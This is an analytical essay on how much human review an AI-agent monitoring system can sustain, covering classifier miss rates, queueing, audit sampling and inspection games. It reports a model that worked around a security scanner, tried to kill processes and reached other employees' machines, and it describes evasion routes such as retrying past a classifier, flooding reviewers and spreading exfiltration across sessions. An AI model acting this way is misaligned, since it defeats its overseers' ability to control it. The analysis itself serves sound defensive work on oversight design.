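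A retry also gives a harmful action another chance to get through. Claude Code's classifier missed 17 per cent of real overreach in Anthropic's test. If an agent makes three attempts at the same harmful goal and the classifier judges each one independently, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 per cent. The three-denial limit doesn't help if the second attempt succeeds. Similar attempts would probably get similar verdicts, which lowers the risk, but an agent that learns from each denial could raise it.

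After its long-running model worked around a security scanner, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user when it detects that the model may be bypassing a restriction. The user then inspects the work and decides whether to continue. Pausing is sensible for a model known to keep trying after a refusal. But such a model is useful because it can work for hours or days without supervision, and a false alarm at midnight could leave it idle until morning.

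To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The company reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that all the misses were of low severity, but it doesn't give the number of cases. The model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour, because its outputs vary and OpenAI couldn't recreate every environment exactly. A run without serious harm could therefore mean that the model never attempted any.

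One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran and did no damage. In another, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried to reach some of other employees' machines, without a good reason. These cases suggest that the severity ratings depended partly on luck.

OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. It says the change did not weaken the safeguards and that it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It has not published the number of pauses before or after the change, or how often users found that a pause was a false alarm.

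## Human review capacity and its division between steps and whole sessions

Every pause and every alarm takes up someone's time. The invented company's reviewers can handle only 100 cases a day, which limits how sensitive the monitor can be.

### How capacity sets the threshold

Suppose the monitor catches eight of the day's ten harmful sessions, which leaves 92 reviews for false alarms. With 9,990 harmless sessions a day, the false-positive rate can be at most 92/9,990, or about 0.92 per cent per session. If one flagged step flags the whole session and the monitor makes 200 independent checks, the limit is about 0.005 per cent per check, or one false alarm in roughly 22,000 checks. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, which is more than 80 times that limit.

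The allowed rate also falls as the company grows. If sessions and detections both double and the staff stays the same, it falls to 0.42 per cent per session.

The company could avoid choosing a threshold by ranking the day's sessions and reviewing them from the top until time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recommend this for security alerts because hand-set thresholds usually produce too many cases or too few. Ranking works for after-the-fact checks, but a monitor that has to pause an agent at step 120 can't wait for the day's ranking, so it still needs a fixed threshold.

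The company also shouldn't plan to fill all 100 reviews, because flags don't arrive evenly. Suppose it has five reviewers, each with 400 minutes a day for cases, and a case takes 20 minutes on average. The *utilisation* of the team is

*u* = (flags per day × minutes per case) / (reviewers × minutes each has per day).

With 80 flags a day, this is 1,600/2,000, or 80 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent to work off a backlog. If a change to the agent produces 50 extra flags in one day, a team that normally gets 80 flags a day clears the backlog in two and a half days, while a team that normally gets 99 needs 50 days. The table also shows the average wait before a review starts, calculated from a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times.

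| Flags per day | Utilisation | Average wait, in working time | Time to clear 50 extra flags |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 80% | 11 minutes | 2.5 days |
| 90 | 90% | 31 minutes | 5 days |
| 95 | 95% | 70 minutes | 10 days |
| 99 | 99% | 6.5 hours | 50 days |

At 100 or more flags a day, the backlog grows without limit. The wait matters most when the monitor has paused the agent. At 99 flags a day, the average paused session would sit idle for about a working day. To keep waits near ten minutes, the company has to aim for 80 flags a day, which lowers the allowed false-positive rate to 0.72 per cent per session.

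### How much harm people catch

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. In the largest test of this on coding agents, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a workspace built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent).

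The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so a second check by people like these would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic makes the classifier and ran the study to support a change in its product. The testers had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them careless, though they also knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked. Still, these problems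 can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but most commands are also harmless and should be approved, and users may reject a plan only because they would do the job differently. The difference in rejection rates is therefore better evidence that people engage with plans than that they would detect harm in them.

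Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in a smaller study with fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants approved 40 per cent of these overreaching actions. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt.

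For a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participants to review. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but still approved 46 per cent of the overreach. A filter that removes harmless cases may therefore save reviewers' time without making them stricter. But participants probably approved some of the overreach because they had no objection to it. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider harmful. Without that action, the first group's approval rate for overreach falls to 32 per cent.

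Yan also let a third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the third group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. Participants chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

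None of these people were trained reviewers whose job is to examine flagged cases, so the results apply most directly to users who approve actions in the middle of other work. For such users, more prompts can reduce safety. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. In a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 22 per cent got through when the reviewer was sent 72 per cent of the actions. Turan chose the rate of decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that the best share of actions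 to review could be below 100 per cent.

In the same model, an attacker can overload the reviewer with routine actions. If the reviewer's capacity is 25 and the guard sends the reviewer 88 per cent of routine actions, an attacker who first triggers 50 routine actions gets a malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

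A company can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this as direct evidence of whether reviewers' judgement has declined. Five planted cases a day would use 5 per cent of the invented company's review capacity and give 100 results in 20 days. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 cases, their true detection rate would plausibly be between 71 and 87 per cent.

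### What happened in security teams

Teams that watch company networks for intruders have had too many alerts for decades. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each. It also says that two-thirds of security teams can't keep up.

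As a result, teams leave many alerts uninvestigated, though estimates of how many differ widely. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a survey of 250 professionals in which teams failed to investigate an average of 28 per cent. Sixty per cent of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* describes a survey of 1,450 professionals in which 63 per cent of alerts went unaddressed. Security vendors have an interest in making the problem look large, and they carried out both surveys. A vendor also sponsored the SANS paper.

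Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At the invented company, 8 per cent of flagged sessions are true positives, which is 800 times that share. Its reviewers would therefore have far more reason than those analysts to take each case seriously.

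Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by quantities a company can track: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The evidence they cite for that fall comes mostly from analysts' own accounts. They also describe how overloaded analysts cope, for example by suppressing whole classes of alerts or relying on the severity label. Claude Code users do much the same when they write a rule that allows every Python command.

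### What a reviewer gets from each kind of alarm

An alarm about a single step is quick to read, but people, like classifiers, have difficulty judging a command that doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approvals off or allowed everything. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

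The reviewer who receives only the upload at step 120 has a similar problem. The alarm shows the names of the folder and the server, but the agent copied the customer list thirty steps earlier. The reviewer can approve the upload in eight seconds, or search the log and lose most of the time that a step alarm was supposed to save.

A session alarm gives the reviewer the full context, but it takes much longer to review than an alarm on a single step. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists checked errors that language models had flagged in agent trajectories. With the whole trajectory available, they took about 20 minutes per customer-service session and 30 minutes per coding session. In *TRAIL* (2025), finding and labelling the errors took 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory, and each of four later rounds of verification added 20 minutes. *MAADBench*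 (2026), which compares such times, reports 27.5 minutes per person for another collection.

A finished session at the invented company has a history of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, which would take about five hours to read in full at 250 words a minute. The assumed 20 minutes per case is realistic only if the monitor points to the relevant steps or gives the reviewer a short ledger to start from.

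Even with the whole history, people often disagree about where a session went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the step that caused each long agent run to fail, with factual summaries to guide them. When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step in 40 per cent of cases and differed by more than 20 steps in 38 per cent. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators agreed well, but they only had to judge steps that a model had already flagged. A session alarm that lists the suspicious steps therefore probably makes reviews more consistent as well as faster.

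The company could also divide the review of very long sessions into parts. *BRA-Audit* (2026) places a limited number of language-model checks along a multi-agent run. Each successful check marks a trusted starting point, and the next check reads only what came after it. A person reviewing a week-long session could work the same way and would have less work to undo after finding a problem. This approach would fail if the first review wrongly cleared a step that mattered later.

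The choice of reviewer also matters. When OpenAI's monitor pauses its long-running model, the user decides whether the alarm was false. The user knows best what they asked for, but also wants the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. The roughly seven alerts a day about OpenAI's internal coding agents go instead to specialists in safety oversight and security incidents, according to IT Brief UK. If each alert took half an hour, reviewing them would take less than four hours a day.

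### When a finding is worth someone's time

OpenAI has published a rule for a related problem, namely which comments an automated code reviewer should show to programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

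For the invented company, *P*(correct) is the alarm's precision. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and each false alarm costs another $5 by interrupting someone's work. A session alarm with a precision of 8 per cent and a 20-minute review is worth opening if a correct alarm would prevent more than (20 + 0.92 × 5)/0.08, or about $310, of harm. For a step alarm with a precision of 1 per cent, the threshold is higher, at about $700, even though the review takes only two minutes.

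Trębacz and colleagues accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because they expect people to bypass a noisy tool. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. That suggests most comments are useful, though people sometimes act on a wrong suggestion.

This preference for precision doesn't apply to rare, expensive harm. If a leaked customer list costs $1 million, reviewing a random session prevents $1,000 of damage on average, since one session in 1,000 is harmful. That is 50 times the cost of the review, assuming the reviewer always recognises the harm in time to stop it. By OpenAI's rule, the company should have someone review every session, or at least hire many more reviewers. The audit budget depends on how many reviewers the company chooses to hire, so a company that treats it as fixed may be accepting far more harm than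 it would choose to.

### Splitting a fixed budget

As long as the budget is fixed, each review also costs the company the chance to open another case. Suppose six of the day's ten harmful sessions contain a step that looks alarming on its own, and the other four are harmful only in sequence. The company keeps one queue of step alarms and one of session alarms, both with the most suspicious cases first. Cases further down are less likely to be real, so each extra review finds less. A simple formula for this is that *x* reviews find

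*H*(1 − *e*^(−*x*/40))

of the *H* harmful sessions that a queue could reveal. The first 40 reviews then find 63 per cent of them, and the next 40 find 63 per cent of the rest.

If all reviews take equally long, the company should move reviews to the queue where one more would find more harmful sessions, until it would find the same number in either. With 100 reviews, the best split is 58 step reviews and 42 session reviews, where one more review in either queue would find another 0.035 harmful sessions. This split catches 7.2 of the ten harmful sessions.

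When review times differ, the company should compare the extra detections per *minute*. The table gives the best split of 2,000 minutes under several assumptions.

| Harm visible in one step / only in sequence | Minutes per step / session review | Step reviews | Session reviews | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 / 4 | 20 / 20 | 58 | 42 | 7.2 |
| 6 / 4 | 5 / 20 | 137 | 66 | 9.0 |
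| 6 / 4 | 20 / 40 | 63 | 19 | 6.2 |
| 9 / 1 | 20 / 20 | 94 | 6 | 8.3 |
| 2 / 8 | 20 / 20 | 22 | 78 | 7.7 |

Most of the time saved by faster step reviews goes to session reviews. When a step review takes five minutes instead of 20, reviewers open more than twice as many step alarms, and the share of their time spent on sessions still rises from 42 per cent to two-thirds. If session reviews take 40 minutes, the company should open fewer than half as many sessions.

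Dividing reviews between steps and whole sessions matters more than the exact split, so a company that is unsure of its numbers loses little by choosing a rough division. In the first row, an equal division would catch 7.1 harmful sessions instead of 7.2, while using every review on step alarms would catch only 5.5.

The example leaves out several things that could change how review time should be divided between steps and sessions. A session review can also uncover harm that was visible in one step, which makes session reviews more valuable than they appear here. A reviewer with little context will wrongly clear some step alarms. If one kind of harm is usually worse, the company should give more weight to detections of that kind.

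Dividing the time between both queues is right only because each further review finds less. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about an inspector who watches two parties. The inspector should divide effort between them if extra effort brings diminishing returns, but should choose one at random and concentrate on it if returns are increasing. Reading a single session may bring increasing returns, because a reviewer can rarely spot a plan that unfolds over 100 steps from the first minute of a long log. If the company spread its 2,000 minutes over all 10,000 sessions, reviewers would have 12 seconds for each and would find almost nothing.

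The hardest figure to obtain is the proportion of harms that are visible in a single step rather than only across a sequence. A company that reviews only step alarms will find only the first kind, so its records will make ignoring sequences seem justified.

### Random audits of unflagged sessions

To find out what its alarms miss, the company can have people review randomly chosen sessions that the monitor did not flag. If *n* such reviews find no harm, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the unflagged sessions are harmful. For 300 reviews, this limit is 1 per cent, because if 1 per cent of the unflagged sessions were harmful, the chance of finding no harm in 300 reviews would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

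That is a weak result when harm is rare. The monitor flags 100 sessions a day and leaves 9,900 unflagged, two of them harmful. A limit of 1 per cent would allow up to 99 harmful sessions among those 9,900. A random sample of 300 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including either harmful session, so the audit would probably find no harmful sessions whether the monitor missed two a day or none.

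The company would need about 15,000 clean reviews, or 150 days of its entire review capacity, to lower the limit to the true rate of 0.02 per cent. At ten audits a day, those reviews would take about four years, and both the agent and the monitor would have changed many times in that period. Imperfect reviewers weaken the result further. If they recognise only 60 per cent of the harm in the sessions they read, 300 clean reviews rule out only rates above about 1.7 per cent.

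The company's audits can find more harm if more of them go to sessions where missed harm is likely. If one of the two missed sessions is among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged ones, reviewing a session from that group is ten times as likely to find harm as reviewing a random unflagged session. But harm that emerges only from a sequence of steps may receive low scores throughout, and only audits of sessions chosen without regard to score have a fair chance of finding it.

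Random audits are much better at detecting a monitor that has failed badly. If an update caused the monitor to miss a new kind of misuse that occurs in 2 per cent of sessions, a review of 100 random sessions would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one case.

### When the other side can adapt

So far we have assumed that harm occurs at a fixed rate. But a malicious user or employee may consider the chance of getting caught when deciding whether to act. *Inspection games* model this as a contest between an inspector, who uses resources on each inspection, and someone tempted to break a rule.

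In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, a violator gains *l* if nobody catches them and pays a fine *f* if somebody does. An inspection costs *c* and uncovers a violation with probability *λ*. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, nobody violates and the inspections are wasted, but if the inspector stops, violations pay again. In equilibrium, both act at random:

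inspection rate = *l* / (*λ*(*l* + *f*)), violation rate = *c* / (*λ*(*l* + *f*)).

At that inspection rate, a violation brings no profit on average. If inspections uncover 80 per cent of violations and the fine is nine times the gain, the inspector has to check 12.5 per cent of cases. For the invented company, that would be 1,250 sessions a day.

If the company used all 100 reviews on randomly chosen sessions, it would check 1 per cent of sessions, and a violator would have a 0.8 per cent chance of being caught. The fine would have to be at least 124 times the gain to deter anyone. If a monitor flags 80 per cent of harmful sessions and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those, the chance of being caught rises to 64 per cent, and a fine of slightly more than half the gain is enough. But only the random audits can catch an attacker who has learned what the monitor misses.

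*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which a *solver* produces answers and an *auditor*, rewarded for catching bad ones, decides whether to check. At equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the rate of auditing but does not change the rate of misconduct. When the solver behaves better, the auditor has less to find, so it checks less until misconduct becomes worthwhile again. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, larger penalties do reduce violations, because the inspector collects the fine and so has more reason to check.

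A company would recreate this cycle if it cut its review team each time the reviewers found nothing. It can avoid this by committing to a fixed level of auditing. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector must spread a few inspections over many periods, and the person being inspected can count them. If the inspector can commit in advance to the right random schedule, that person obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The invented company therefore has a reason not to use up all its reviews by noon.

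*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) finds that, under one assumption about the agents, an auditor does as well with fixed audit rates as with rates adjusted after seeing the agents' reports. But the agents in that model report private information about themselves, as benefit applicants might, so the result is only loosely relevant to a monitor that observes what an agent does.

Attackers can also respond to how the company divides its budget. In *Audit Games* (2013), an auditor can check only one of several targets, and the attacker chooses the best target given the audit probabilities. If the invented company gets very good at catching harm in single steps, attackers have a reason to spread the harm over many steps, and last year's mix of cases becomes a poor predictor of next year's.

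Attackers may also flood one queue to draw reviewers away from the other. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) offers a defence for database audits that limits how much of the budget each type of alert can use and randomises the order in which the auditor works through the types. If the company reserved 800 of its 2,000 minutes for session alarms, even a thousand false step alarms could not use up those 800 minutes.

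These games suit people better than deployed agents. A user can lose an account and an employee can lose a job, but a model whose weights are fixed doesn't learn from a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues apply their game during training, when penalising a behaviour makes it less likely. They say a model has an incentive to behave in some way only in the sense that training makes that behaviour more likely. In their experiments with a small coding model, adjusting the rewards during training cut false claims that code was correct by up to 52 per cent.

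### Searching many sessions together

Some harm isn't visible even in a complete session. An attacker could copy a customer list over 50 sessions, a few hundred rows at a time, and give each session an ordinary-looking task. A reviewer who opened any one of them would probably clear it, including during a random audit.

To find such a pattern, the company has to combine evidence across sessions that share a user, a file or an outside server. Security teams do this with *risk-based alerting*. Each alert adds to a score for the user or computer involved, and an analyst looks only when the score is high enough. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these would justify a review on its own, but all three on the same machine within a day may mean that an intruder is stealing data.

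Uetz and colleagues tested this approach on eight sets of alerts. They raised an alert's priority if many alerts, or many *different* alerts, had affected the same machine or user at around the same time. Alerts also gained priority if they were rare, had a severe label, or did not recur at regular intervals. The combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone and 0.87 for the best single criterion. It required no training data and almost no computation.

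Four of the five environments were test beds with simulated attacks, and an AUC of 0.92 can still mean many false alarms when attacks are very rare. But the method is attractive for agent monitoring because it can reuse scores the company has already computed. A moderately suspicious score that may deserve no attention in one session probably deserves it when it appears in 20 sessions that all send data to one server.

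If every session looks innocent, scores won't help, and a model has to compare what the agents did in different sessions. It can't read all of them at once, because a day's history is a billion tokens, 1,000 times the size of a million-token context window. Checking every pair of sessions is also impractical, since 10,000 sessions form about 50 million pairs. Ledgers about 4 per cent as long as the sessions would reduce the text to 40 million tokens, which would cost $80 to read once on Sonnet 5.5, plus the cost of writing them. The company could then group the ledgers by user or destination and have the model search within each group, but this would miss an attacker who used a new account and a new server every time.

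Confirming a real pattern also takes a lot of reviewers' time. At 20 minutes each, the 50 sessions that copied the customer list would take nearly 17 hours to review, half the team's time for the day.
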